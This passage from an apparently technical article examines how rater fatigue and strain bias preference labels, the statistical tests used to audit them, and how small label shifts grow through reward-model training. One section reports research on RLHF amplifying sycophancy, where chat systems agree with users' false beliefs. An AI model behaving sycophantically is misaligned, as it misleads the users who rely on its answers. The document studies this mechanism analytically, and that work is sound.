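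Someone can have a high ratio and still rate consistently. Suppose one person rates every self-harm prompt 90, while another gives 90 to requests for methods and 10 to questions about prevention. The first person's ratings don't vary within the theme, so their ratio is zero. The second has a higher ratio and a lower average rating, even if both would repeat every rating exactly. The gap may therefore partly reflect differences in what people consider harmful. The gap is also between two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

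The earlier figure of 18.6% for prompts whose majority verdict on harm changed after filtering comes from simulated panels of five annotators, with ratings above 50 counted as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% appears to come from adding these two counts. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict on only 17 prompts, or 11.3%.

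A changed verdict doesn't show which panel was right. Some verdicts would probably change with any new panel, because Li and colleagues deliberately took nearly two thirds of the prompts from the middle of the harm range, where majorities are narrow. Counting the verdicts that change when a random half of the annotators is removed would give a baseline.

### Controlling for a proxy score

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair. An auditor can then use an existing reward model or AI judge to estimate how good each response is. The difference between these proxy scores becomes a control:

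log-odds(longer response) = a + m × (proxy score of longer − proxy score of shorter) + δ × tired

If tired raters saw more pairs in which the longer response was better, controlling for an imperfect quality proxy removes only part of that difference. Suppose the longer response's true advantage, in log-odds, averages 0 in the pairs rested raters saw and 0.4 in the pairs tired raters saw. If the proxy difference has a reliability of 0.6 within each group, controlling for it removes about 60% of the 0.4. The remaining 0.16 looks like an effect of fatigue and would raise the probability of choosing the longer response from 50% to 54%.

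The quality of proxies varies widely between tasks. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), an AI judge's scores matched the majority of three human raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs of dementia-care responses. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the match was 72.0%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge matched only 58.1% of people's strong preferences. Always choosing the response written without the user's memories would have matched 55.0%. If people repeat 73.9% of their strong preferences, even a proxy that always chose the response a person usually prefers would match only about 85% of single labels.

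Proxies also tend to be weakest where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI and human labels in 14 text-labelling studies. In the half of the studies where people agreed more, agreement between people averaged 0.61, and agreement between people and each AI model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other half, agreement between people averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. If preference data follow this pattern, a proxy will be least accurate on close pairs, where a rater's state can most easily change the choice.

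A proxy can also have its own biases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the response that used their memories in 45.0% of pairs, while an AI judge chose it in 67.2% and a reward model in 81.1%. A constant bias of this kind cancels out in a comparison between tired and rested raters if both groups saw the same mix of pairs, but in that case the auditor would not need the proxy.

A proxy trained on the labels under audit can hide the effect the auditor is looking for. Suppose a vendor sends all prompts about personal crises to strained raters, and strain raises the weight they give to warmth from 0.5 to 1. A reward model trained on the vendor's labels takes the prompt as input, so it learns to give warmth a weight of 1 on crisis prompts and 0.5 elsewhere. When the auditor controls for the model's scores, the strained raters choose exactly as the model predicts, and the estimated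 effect of strain is zero. Training the model on half the data and auditing the other half does not help, because the vendor routed both halves in the same way.

A better proxy would be trained on labels from rested raters who saw every kind of prompt. An outside reward model is a weaker alternative because it may favour the same styles as the raters. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* found that both human raters in preference data and open reward models favour responses containing "rather than" and similar contrasts. Controlling for such a model's scores could remove part of a real change in how much raters like that style.

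### Why no test works for every kind of content

The auditor wants to test conditional independence, meaning that the label does not depend on the rater's state once the prompt and the two responses are fixed. If the same pairs recur in both states, and chance decided which raters were rested and which were tired, the auditor can run the test by shuffling the "rested" and "tired" marks within each pair. This fails if almost every pair is unique, because a pair that was rated only once has no marks to shuffle.

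Shah and Peters (2020) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no conditional independence test works in general when the variable held fixed is continuous, like a measurement with unlimited decimal places. Any test that keeps false alarms at 5% in every situation where conditional independence holds has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence, however large the sample. This is because some fine detail of the content might influence both who saw the pair and which response they chose, and a finite sample cannot rule out every such detail. Long texts almost never repeat, so an auditor faces much the same difficulty even though text is not continuous.

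Every useful test therefore needs an assumption, such as that similar content leads to similar choices. The generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters propose, relies on two predictions:

1. Predict from the content how likely the rater is to choose the longer response.
2. Predict from the content how likely the rater is to be tired.
3. For each label, subtract each prediction from what actually happened (1 or 0) and multiply the two remainders.
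4. Average these products and divide by the standard error.

If the two predictions are 60% and 30%, and a tired rater chooses the longer response, the product of the prediction errors is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If state makes no difference, these products should average about zero. The test's accuracy depends on the product of the two prediction errors, so two fairly good predictions can be enough. The test can miss an effect that changes direction, for example if tired raters prefer longer answers to factual questions and shorter ones to emotional questions.

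*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) traces the excess false alarms of a popular family of tests to errors in estimating how the control variable affects the other two variables. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, reports that the power of most tests falls sharply as more controls are added. With 500 labels and 300 measured text features as controls, a partial correlation test has only 197 degrees of freedom, the amount of independent information available for the test.

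### Redrawing the assignment

An auditor who knows how the platform assigned the labels can avoid modelling the raters' choices altogether. Candès and colleagues (2018), in *Panning for Gold*, introduced the conditional randomisation test for situations like this. Suppose the platform scheduled crisis prompts late in a session 30% of the time and other prompts late 50% of the time, with a separate random draw for each:

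1. Calculate a statistic, such as how much more often raters chose the longer response late than early, after subtracting a proxy's predictions.
2. Keep every pair and every label as they are, but draw new early and late marks, with a 30% chance of "late" for crisis prompts and 50% for the rest.
3. Calculate the statistic again, and repeat until there are 9,999 redrawn results.
4. Calculate the p-value as in a permutation test.

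An ordinary shuffle of all the marks treats crisis prompts as equally likely to come early or late. If raters choose shorter responses to crisis prompts, the uneven schedule could then look like an effect of time. Redrawing the marks with the true probabilities builds the uneven schedule into every simulated dataset.

The false-alarm rate is correct whatever statistic the auditor uses, so a poor proxy can make this test miss real effects but cannot add false alarms. This holds even for a proxy trained on the audited labels, as long as its training did not use the early and late marks, though such a proxy may hide much of a real effect. *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X* (2020) proves that, against one specific alternative, the most powerful statistic is the likelihood of the labels under that alternative. An auditor who suspects a shift towards warmth should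 therefore build that shift into the statistic instead of using a general measure of difference.

The probabilities must describe what the platform did. If each rater had a fixed number of late places, the draws were not independent, so the auditor should rerun the whole scheduling program with new random numbers. Like shuffling, redrawing is not valid if raters' earlier answers influenced their later assignments. If the auditor estimates the probabilities from logs, errors in those estimates can again cause false alarms.

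A platform can assign times, breaks and the order of prompts, but not fatigue or mood. The test can therefore establish that labels depend on late placement or a break schedule, given the content. Self-reported fatigue isn't assigned with known probabilities, and it may depend on the pair the rater has just read. To test for its effect, the auditor would have to estimate how likely each rater was to report being tired given the content they saw, which requires the assumptions this test was meant to avoid.

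## What the tests cannot establish without ground truth

Suppose a platform assigns pairs at random, rested and tired raters judge the same pairs, and their choices differ by far more than chance would explain. The developer still cannot determine which labels to trust by testing the labels alone.

### One table, two worlds

Each of 1,000 pairs contains a warmer response and a cooler one. One rested and one tired rater judge every pair, with these invented results:

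| | Tired rater chose warmer | Tired rater chose cooler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rested rater chose warmer | 350 | 50 |
| Rested rater chose cooler | 250 | 350 |

The tired raters chose the warmer response in 600 pairs and the rested raters in 400. They disagreed on 300 pairs, and in 250 of those the tired raters chose the warmer response. A split that uneven would almost never occur by chance, so the labels clearly depend on the raters' state.

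At least three different situations would produce exactly this table. In the first, the rested raters always pick the better response, so the warmer response is better in 400 pairs and the tired raters got 300 pairs wrong, mostly by overrating warmth. In the second, the tired raters are always right, so the warmer response is better in 600 pairs and the rested raters got 300 wrong, mostly by underrating warmth. In the third, each group is wrong on half of the disputed pairs.

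If every pair has a better response, exactly one of the two raters is right on each disputed pair, so the groups' accuracy can differ by at most 30 percentage points in either direction, even if neither group is always right. Labeling another million pairs would give a more precise estimate of the 30% disagreement rate but would not narrow that range. On the 700 pairs where the raters agree, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

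Tired people may well judge worse on tasks with known answers, but this doesn't show that they are worse at comparing responses. A rater at the end of a hard day might notice that a reply to a grieving person is cold, when a fresh rater notices only that it is concise. Consistency doesn't show which rater judges better either, since someone who always picks the longer response will repeat every judgement perfectly.

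Added noise is a partial exception. Rested and tired raters have the same preference, and the tired raters' labels only provide less information about it. But that preference may still be a bad guide to quality.

### When everyone is in the same state

The tests all compare labels from different conditions, so they cannot detect strain that is the same for every rater all the time. Let w₀ be the weight that unstrained raters give to warmth, and let strain add g. The labels then let us estimate only the sum w₀ + g. Raters whose weight rises from 0.5 to 1 under strain give the same labels as unstrained raters whose weight is 1.

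A little variation in raters' exposure is only limited help in estimating how they would judge without strain. Suppose raters spend between four and eight hours a day on distressing prompts, and the weight on warmth rises from 0.9 at four hours to 1.0 at eight. Extending a straight line back to zero hours gives an unstrained weight of 0.8. But if most of the effect comes in the first hour, the unstrained weight could be 0.4, and the data could not show this because no rater worked so few hours.

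Developers usually test a reward model by checking whether it predicts preference labels that they held back from training, and this test has the same weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the test will not detect an effect the raters share if the held-back labels come from the same affected raters. Reproducing the effect will instead raise the model's score.

### The anchor problem in educational testing

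Educational testers face a similar difficulty when they check an exam question for differential item functioning, which means that pupils of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. Testers can't observe ability directly, so they have to infer it from the same exam answers.

In the simplest model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. If everyone in a group had 1 point less ability and every question were 1 point easier for that group, the probability of each correct answer would stay the same. *Multi-Group Regularized Gaussian Variational Estimation* explains that a test on which every question is harder for one group is equivalent to one on which that group has lower average ability.

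Preference data have the same structure when the pairs change over time:

log-odds(warmer response) = raters' taste for warmth + case for warmth in this pair

*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of methods for this problem, gives a numerical example of how far two explanations can differ. The table keeps the example's numbers but replaces exam questions with five kinds of prompt, and groups of pupils with labels from March and June.

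| Change from March to June | Facts | Code | Travel | Work stress | Grief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed log-odds of choosing the warmer response | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Case for warmth, if raters' taste stayed the same | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Case for warmth, if raters' taste rose by 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The labels fit two explanations equally well. Either raters' taste for warmth stayed the same and the grief and work-stress pairs changed, or their taste rose by 0.8, the grief pairs stayed the same, and the other four kinds of pairs changed. Only comparisons between kinds of prompt are reliable. Under both explanations, the case for warmth rose by 0.2 more on grief prompts than on work-stress prompts.

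To choose between the explanations, the auditor needs an anchor, which is an item known to be unaffected. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that a common shift of this kind is the only ambiguity in its model when there are at least three items and very large groups, so one reliable anchor would resolve it. An auditor who used the grief pairs as the anchor, wrongly assuming that they had not changed, would arrive at the last row of the table and report a change in taste that never happened.

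Some methods look for anchors in the data by assuming that most items are unaffected. One picks the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute changes, which here gives no change in taste. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, instead look for the shift at which a few items account for most of the difference between groups. They acknowledge that there is no way to check whether the selection worked on real data. Assuming that most items are unaffected is reasonable if strain mainly affects prompts about distress and most of the dataset is about other things, but it would be a poor assumption for a dataset of emotional-support conversations.

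An auditor can often do better than an exam board by giving raters exactly the same pairs in March and in June. Any change in the choices must then come from the raters or their instructions, unless the right answer has changed, as it might for a question about current events. But this only keeps the content the same. As with the table of rested and tired choices, the auditor knows that the raters changed but can't tell whether the change was an improvement.

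Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for finding raters who consistently apply different readings of "helpful", since retesting would miss them. The analysis still needs some pairs that raters would judge the same way under every interpretation.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

One well-known method seems to avoid the need for ground truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records when the true answers were unavailable. Applied to preference labels, the method works roughly like this:

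1. Take the majority choice on each pair as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates against it.
3. Recalculate the probability that each response is the better one, giving more weight to the raters who now appear more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The key assumption is that the raters' answers are independent once the truth is fixed, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. Under this assumption, if two raters are both wrong on a pair, it is a coincidence.

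Three raters are enough to show why agreement can then reveal accuracy. Define a rater's edge as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Suppose each rater is equally accurate whichever side the better response is on. For any two raters,

2 × agreement − 1 = edge of one × edge of the other

If A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A and B will agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. An auditor who knows only these three agreement rates can work backwards:

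edge of A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

This gives the correct accuracy of 90% without anyone checking an answer. The only other solution swaps each rater's accuracy with their error rate, giving 10%, 20% and 30%. The auditor rules it out by assuming that the raters are better than chance.

Now suppose that A is rested and right 80% of the time, while B and C are tired and each right 60% of the time. B and C share a taste for warmth, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They are both right on 55% of pairs, both wrong on 35%, and disagree on the other 10%. A agrees with each of them on 56% of pairs. The same calculation gives these estimates:

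| | A (rested) | B (tired) | C (tired) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Estimated accuracy | 57% | 95% | 95% |

The method has counted the shared error as accuracy, yet the false estimates fit the data perfectly. Three raters with independent errors and accuracies of 57%, 95% and 95% would agree with one another exactly as often as these three do, so a goodness-of-fit test would not detect the problem.

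Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without knowing who has the disease. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for three tests and concludes that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent. More tests, or more raters, allow some checks on the model. But van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found problems with using goodness-of-fit tests to detect dependent errors (*Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*).

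Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, apply the argument to repeated checks of a single preference label. After a rater chooses the longer response, other judges, human or AI, say in turn whether they support the label. If the judges share a bias towards length that outweighs their ability to tell which response is better, a method that treats their verdicts as independent will assign a wrong label a probability that approaches 1 as verdicts accumulate.

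Allowing for the bias avoids false certainty but doesn't show whether the label is correct. Suppose each judge would support a correct label 73% of the time without the bias and a wrong label 73% of the time with it. Further checks can't distinguish these two cases. If the label initially has a 70% chance of being correct and the bias has a 30% chance of being present, the probability of a correct label under Yang and colleagues' formula levels off at 84%, however many judges are asked. A different kind of check can help if the bias affects it differently, for example asking for a fresh choice instead of asking whether the existing label looks right.

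Shared errors among AI judges can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the design-effect formula nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of the questions and a simple majority vote on 72.0%, though Dawid-Skene did slightly better on another dataset.

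These results don't give a figure for human raters. Kohli estimates that people's votes are more independent, but the estimate uses labels drawn from the pooled answers to each question, so it can't detect two particular people making the same mistakes because they worked the same shift.

More elaborate models include the shared influences. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the scores of several AI judges into a quality factor and other common factors, such as a preference for long answers, and reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining the scores. But the scores alone don't show which factor is quality. For continuous scores, *CARE* assumes by default that it is the factor with the strongest influence across judges, and suggests using a small set of human-rated examples where that may be false. If all the raters in a pool work under the same strain,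 the strongest common factor could include that strain.

### Several explanations for one drift

Suppose raters' preference for warm responses grows over two months, and the auditor has ruled out chance. The change could have at least four causes, and which labels to trust depends on the cause.

| Explanation | Labels closer to the target | What else it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fatigue or strain | Probably the early ones | Preferences return at least partly after rest |
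| Learning | Probably the late ones | The change survives a break, and new raters start where the others did |
| Changed guidelines | Those made under the version the developer wants | Experienced and new raters change on the same date |
| Changed responses | Possibly both | Raters judge old pairs as before |

The predictions in the last column can narrow the list. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk advise checking for updates to the guidelines, new versions of the model that writes the responses, and changes in vendor policy. They consider their strain hypothesis weaker if the drift disappears after accounting for these changes. The dispute over parole rulings showed that even the order of the work can produce a pattern that looks like fatigue.

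These predictions are not decisive. Strain may outlast a short break, which would make it look like learning. Raters may also forget part of what they learned over a holiday, and that would look like fatigue. Several causes can also operate at once. For example, a vendor that notices exhausted raters giving poor labels may well rewrite the guidelines.

Even proof that raters learned something would not show that their late labels are better. They may have learned what users need, or that supervisors rarely question a choice of the longer response. Either would produce a lasting change that spreads as raters gain experience.

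### Whether there is a state-free preference

The argument so far depends on one of the two responses really being better, or at least on each rater having a true preference that a bad state distorts. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, drawing on decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whichever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose A over B in a direct comparison yet rate B higher when they score each one separately.

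The same can happen with AI responses. One PRISM participant rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer may seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Neither score has to be a mistake. If a tired rater thinks more about comfort and a rested one more about brevity, then on this view rest is another condition that affects which considerations come to mind.

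Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also think it can be reasonable to train on a constructed preference. For example, someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. But that percentage depends on which contexts the developer samples. If four fifths of the labels come from the end of long shifts, the average mostly describes what people prefer at that point.

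A developer can define a target, such as the choice a rater would make when rested, after reading both responses in full and having time to reconsider. The audit's question is then how far the collected labels depart from that choice. In the table of 1,000 pairs, the tired raters chose the warmer response 20 percentage points more often than the target group did. The developer can't attribute all 300 disagreements to errors caused by fatigue, because two rested raters would also disagree on some pairs.

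Data can't justify the choice of target. A rested rater's considered judgement seems a sensible target for code or medical information. For a reply to a user who can't sleep after a bereavement, that user's own opinion a week later might be a better standard than a well-rested stranger's. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that developers already decide whose preferences count, and in what state, whenever they train on preference labels. Stating a target makes that decision explicit and lets other people criticise it.

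### What a null result supports

An audit may find no significant difference between labels from rested and tired raters, either because the effect is negligible or because the audit was too small to detect it. An equivalence test distinguishes these cases. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger.

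With a margin of 2 percentage points, the auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference of +2 points or more and one against −2 points or less. Rejecting both at the 5% level amounts to finding that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. Suppose tired raters choose the longer response 0.8 points more often than rested raters, and both rates are close to 50%:

| Independent labels in each state | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
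| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | −1.2 to 2.8 | −0.8 to 2.4 | Inconclusive |
| 20,000 | −0.2 to 1.8 | 0.0 to 1.6 | No effect detected, and any effect is probably below 2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.2 | A real effect, but below 2 points |

The audits with 5,000 and 20,000 labels would both report "no significant difference", but only the larger one supports the claim that the effect is small. If the true difference is zero, an audit needs about 4,760 independent labels in each state to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is below 3 points. This is slightly more than the 4,400 needed to detect a 3-point difference. Clustering by rater increases both numbers.

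The auditor must set the margin before seeing the results, because it is easy to decide afterward that 2.5 points is negligible. The margin should depend on how much a shift of that size would change the reward model.

A tight interval around zero applies only to what the audit measured. If prompts about grief make up a fifth of the data, a rise of 8 points on those prompts and a fall of 2 points on the rest would average to zero. The auditor should therefore report an interval for each kind of prompt that matters. Measuring the rater's state poorly also makes a null result look stronger than it is, because it shrinks the upper bound along with the estimate.

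An auditor can check whether an audit could have found an effect by adding a known one to a copy of the data. The auditor changes enough of the labels given by tired raters to create a shift of 3 points, then runs the whole analysis again. If the analysis misses this shift, it might also have missed a real one.

### A small amount of outside evidence

The two-worlds table leaves the difference in accuracy anywhere between −30 and +30 points. A small amount of outside evidence narrows this range quickly. The developer can draw 60 of the 300 disputed pairs at random and ask experts to judge them, without telling the experts who chose what. Suppose the experts side with the rested rater on 42 pairs, or 70%. Rested raters are then more accurate, by the experts' standard, by

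30 points × (2 × 0.70 − 1) = 12 points

The 95% interval for the 70% implies that this difference is between about 4 and 18 points. The experts don't need to review the 700 pairs on which the raters agreed, because those pairs don't affect the difference. They would have to review some of those pairs to estimate either group's overall accuracy.

Partial ground truth can also make methods like Dawid and Skene's more reliable. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, the statisticians Albert and Dodd found that estimates of diagnostic tests' error rates depend heavily on how a model assumes the tests' errors are related, and that the data can almost never show which assumption is right. But the assumption made little difference once the true diagnosis was available for even a small percentage of cases.

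Expert judgement of AI responses is a weaker standard than a confirmed diagnosis, because experts also have personal tastes and bad days. If they work in the same conditions as the raters, or wrote the guidelines that caused a shift, their agreement with one group may only reflect a shared error. The developer should at least have several experts judge each pair independently, in the conditions that the stated target describes.

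Pairs with checkable answers avoid this problem. A program can test whether code runs, and anyone can verify a sum. Liu and colleagues conclude that test questions for preference annotators should have highly certain answers and the same format as ordinary pairs. But questions with such certain answers would probably be too easy to reveal a criterion shift.

An auditor can make the questions more sensitive by using test pairs in which the suspected influence favours the wrong answer. For example, the warmer response in each pair could contain a factual error and the cooler one could be correct. If rested raters choose the warm but wrong response 6% of the time and tired raters choose it 14% of the time, the tired raters are making more mistakes, even if their preferences are constructed during rating.

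An experiment with randomised breaks, like the one described earlier, can show that the schedule changed raters' choices but not which schedule produces better labels. Including pairs whose correct answer can be checked would show which schedule's labels are better, at least for those pairs.

An auditor can't use the checkable pairs to test whether the result extends to matters of taste. Tired raters who miss more factual errors may be reading less carefully, in which case their judgements of tone have probably suffered too. Or they may care more about comfort when tired, which is a mistake when the comforting answer is false but may not be when both answers are true. To find out whether tired raters are worse judges of condolence messages, a developer has to compare their choices on those messages with the stated target.

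## What a detected effect does to a reward model, and what can be done

A developer who has chosen a target still has to decide whether a departure from it is worth correcting. Some effects nearly disappear in training and others grow, depending on the kind of effect and on how strongly the developer optimises the chat system against the reward model.

### How each effect enters the scores

A standard reward model doesn't receive a response's screen position as input, so it can't learn a preference for the left side. If the platform balances the sides, side bias only makes the better response win slightly less often. Suppose A's true lead over B is 1.0 in log-odds and the side term b is 0.5. Raters choose A 81.8% of the time when it is on the left and 62.2% when it is on the right, for an average of 72.0%. The reward model therefore learns a gap of 0.94, the log-odds of 72.0%, instead of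 1.0.

Side bias does more damage when the sides are unbalanced. If two AI models write equally good responses but one model's responses appear on the favoured side 70% of the time, those responses win 54.9% of the comparisons. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.20 in favour of whatever distinguishes that model's style.

The table applies the same calculation to the two invented pairs from the start. A is more accurate but less warm than B, and C is more accurate and warmer than D. The table assumes the reward model fits the average choice rates exactly. The last column gives the ratio of weights that would produce the two gaps.

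| Effect | Gap A − B | Gap C − D | Warmth weight ÷ accuracy weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Side bias of 0.5 in all labels, sides balanced | 0.94 | 1.91 | 0.34 |
| Added noise (c halves) in a fifth of labels | 0.89 | 1.74 | 0.32 |
| Strong criterion shift in a fifth of labels | 0.67 | 2.18 | 0.53 |

Added noise shrinks both gaps but hardly changes what the model rewards, and more labels can make up for the lost precision. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The results still followed the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts, though the fit was slightly looser. The researchers suspect that with noisy labels, larger samples are needed to see the trend clearly.

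With the criterion shift, which more labels cannot correct, the reward model values warmth about 60% more, relative to accuracy, than unaffected raters do.

Even a tiny share of the data can cause a large shift if nothing else in the data contradicts it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every response containing a list from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which only the preferred response had a list. The added pairs, equal to 0.7% of the original dataset, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5% on otherwise identical pairs. The researchers constructed these labels, so the result is not evidence about raters' moods. It does show that the size of the shift depends on the fraction of labels affected among pairs that differ in the suspect feature, here 100%.

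### From a three-point shift to a different chat system

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how a criterion shift would affect the trained system. Let p be the chance that an unaffected rater prefers the warmer of two responses. If a fraction f of the labels come from affected raters, whose chance is higher by d, the average is

(1 − f) × p + f × (p + d) = p + f × d

In the earlier example, f is 0.2 and d is 0.15, so a 50/50 choice becomes 53/47. A reward model fits 50% with a score gap of zero and 53% with a gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12.

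The developer then trains the chat system to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal system gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score / λ)

An extra gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds between the two responses by e^(0.12/λ), which is 3.3 when λ is 0.1. A system that would otherwise have written the two responses equally often now writes the warmer one 77% of the time, so a 3-point shift in the labels changes its behaviour by 27 points.

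The values of f and d are illustrative, not measured. The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits this pair exactly, that training reaches the ideal system, and that nothing else differs between training with and without the affected labels. The result is very sensitive to the penalty. The factor is 1.13 when λ is 1 and about 165,000 when λ is 0.01, and the second figure is clearly not a forecast for a real training run.

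The formula also shows why uniform shrinkage is fairly harmless. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so the developer can undo it by halving λ. Adjusting λ does not work if noise affects only some prompts, such as those that exhausted raters usually get.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the analysis from two responses to everything the system might write. They study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main theorem applies to any property of a response, including unconditional validation. For a property that each response either has or lacks,

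change in frequency = q × (1 − q) × (M₁ − M₀) / M

Here q is the share of the starting system's responses that have the property. M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(score/λ) among responses with and without it, and M is the average over all responses. If q is 50%, M₁ is 3.3 and M₀ is 1, the formula gives the same 27-point rise as before. If q is 1% and M₁ and M₀ are unchanged, the rise is 2 points. Since the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, a few validating responses with very high scores can make the property more common even if validating responses score lower on average.

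Shapira and colleagues also trace the direction of the change to the labels. When optimisation is weak and the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreement becomes more common if raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive. The average log-odds and the overall win rate can favour different responses. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth. The agreeing response wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so training would reduce agreement slightly. An audit based only on win rates could get the direction wrong.

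The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt that contained a false belief, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This result supports the proposed amplification mechanism, but the experiment did not examine the raters or their condition.

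### Why held-back labels cannot reveal the problem

When all the raters share a strain, a reward model that has learned its effects scores better on held-out labels. The table gives the expected accuracy of two reward models when half the pairs resemble A and B and half resemble C and D. Strain raises the weight on warmth from 0.5 to 2.

| Reward model trained on | Tested on strained raters' labels | Tested on rested raters' labels |
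| --- | --- | --- |
| Strained raters' labels | 80% | 57% |
| Rested raters' labels | 67% | 81% |

A developer with only strained raters would see just the first column and choose the first model. Labels from rested raters would reveal the difference, but they would not show which group judges better.

Accuracy can still miss a milder shift. When only a fifth of the labels are affected, the gap between A and B falls from 1.00 to 0.67 but stays positive. The reward model predicts the same winners as before, so its accuracy is unchanged on any set of labels, even though the altered gaps will affect the chat system. A better comparison uses the scores themselves:

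1. Take equal numbers of rested and tired labels on the same pairs, or on pairs that the platform assigned at random.
2. Train a reward model on each set, using the same starting model and settings, and repeat with several random seeds.
3. Train more reward models on random halves of the sessions, ignoring state, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
4. Score a new set of responses with every model. Compare how much each model rewards warmth relative to accuracy, so that a general shrinkage cancels.
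5. Use each model to pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt, and count how often the winner is unusually warm.

The last step measures how the reward model would change what users see, without the cost of training a chat system.

### Remedies and the effects they address

| Remedy | Side bias | Added noise | Criterion shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance the sides | Yes | No | No |
| Add a nuisance term to the loss | Yes, with screen positions | Partly, with state records | Yes, with state records |
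| Give unreliable raters less weight | Partly | Yes | Not if most raters share it |
| Re-label a random subset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter raters or labels | Partly | Yes | Not if most raters share it |
| Use a noise-robust loss | Partly | Yes | Usually not |

**Balancing and nuisance terms.** Random placement is nearly free, so a platform should use it whether or not an audit finds side bias. For existing labels, the developer can include b in the model's predictions during training and drop it when scoring responses. The same approach works for a known state:

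log-odds(left) = score of left − score of right + b + tired × (g · d)

As before, d is the list of feature differences and g is the change in their weights when the rater is tired. The scores then describe the choices raters make when rested, provided the dataset contains enough labels from rested raters and someone recorded the raters' state.

Zhang and colleagues tested a correction that needs no such records. Their reward model had separate outputs for quality and formatting, and training penalised any correlation between the quality output and the amount of bold text or lists. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%. Accuracy on a test set of difficult chat comparisons rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. Deleting all pairs with such formatting also removed the bias, but discarded 57% of the data and reduced accuracy on the same test set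 to 64.4%.

A correction like this also removes any legitimate preference for the feature. That may be acceptable for bold text, but making quality scores independent of warmth would be a mistake if grieving users benefit from warm replies.

**Weighting by reliability.** Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each rater's reliability with the Dawid-Skene method described earlier, give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree, and drop probable ties. They tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat system on preference labels without a separate reward model. On MultiPref, the weighting raised one system's win rate on hard user questions from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered another's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Removing only the labels that raters felt least sure about raised the first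 system's rate to 45.2%, about half the gain from weighting.

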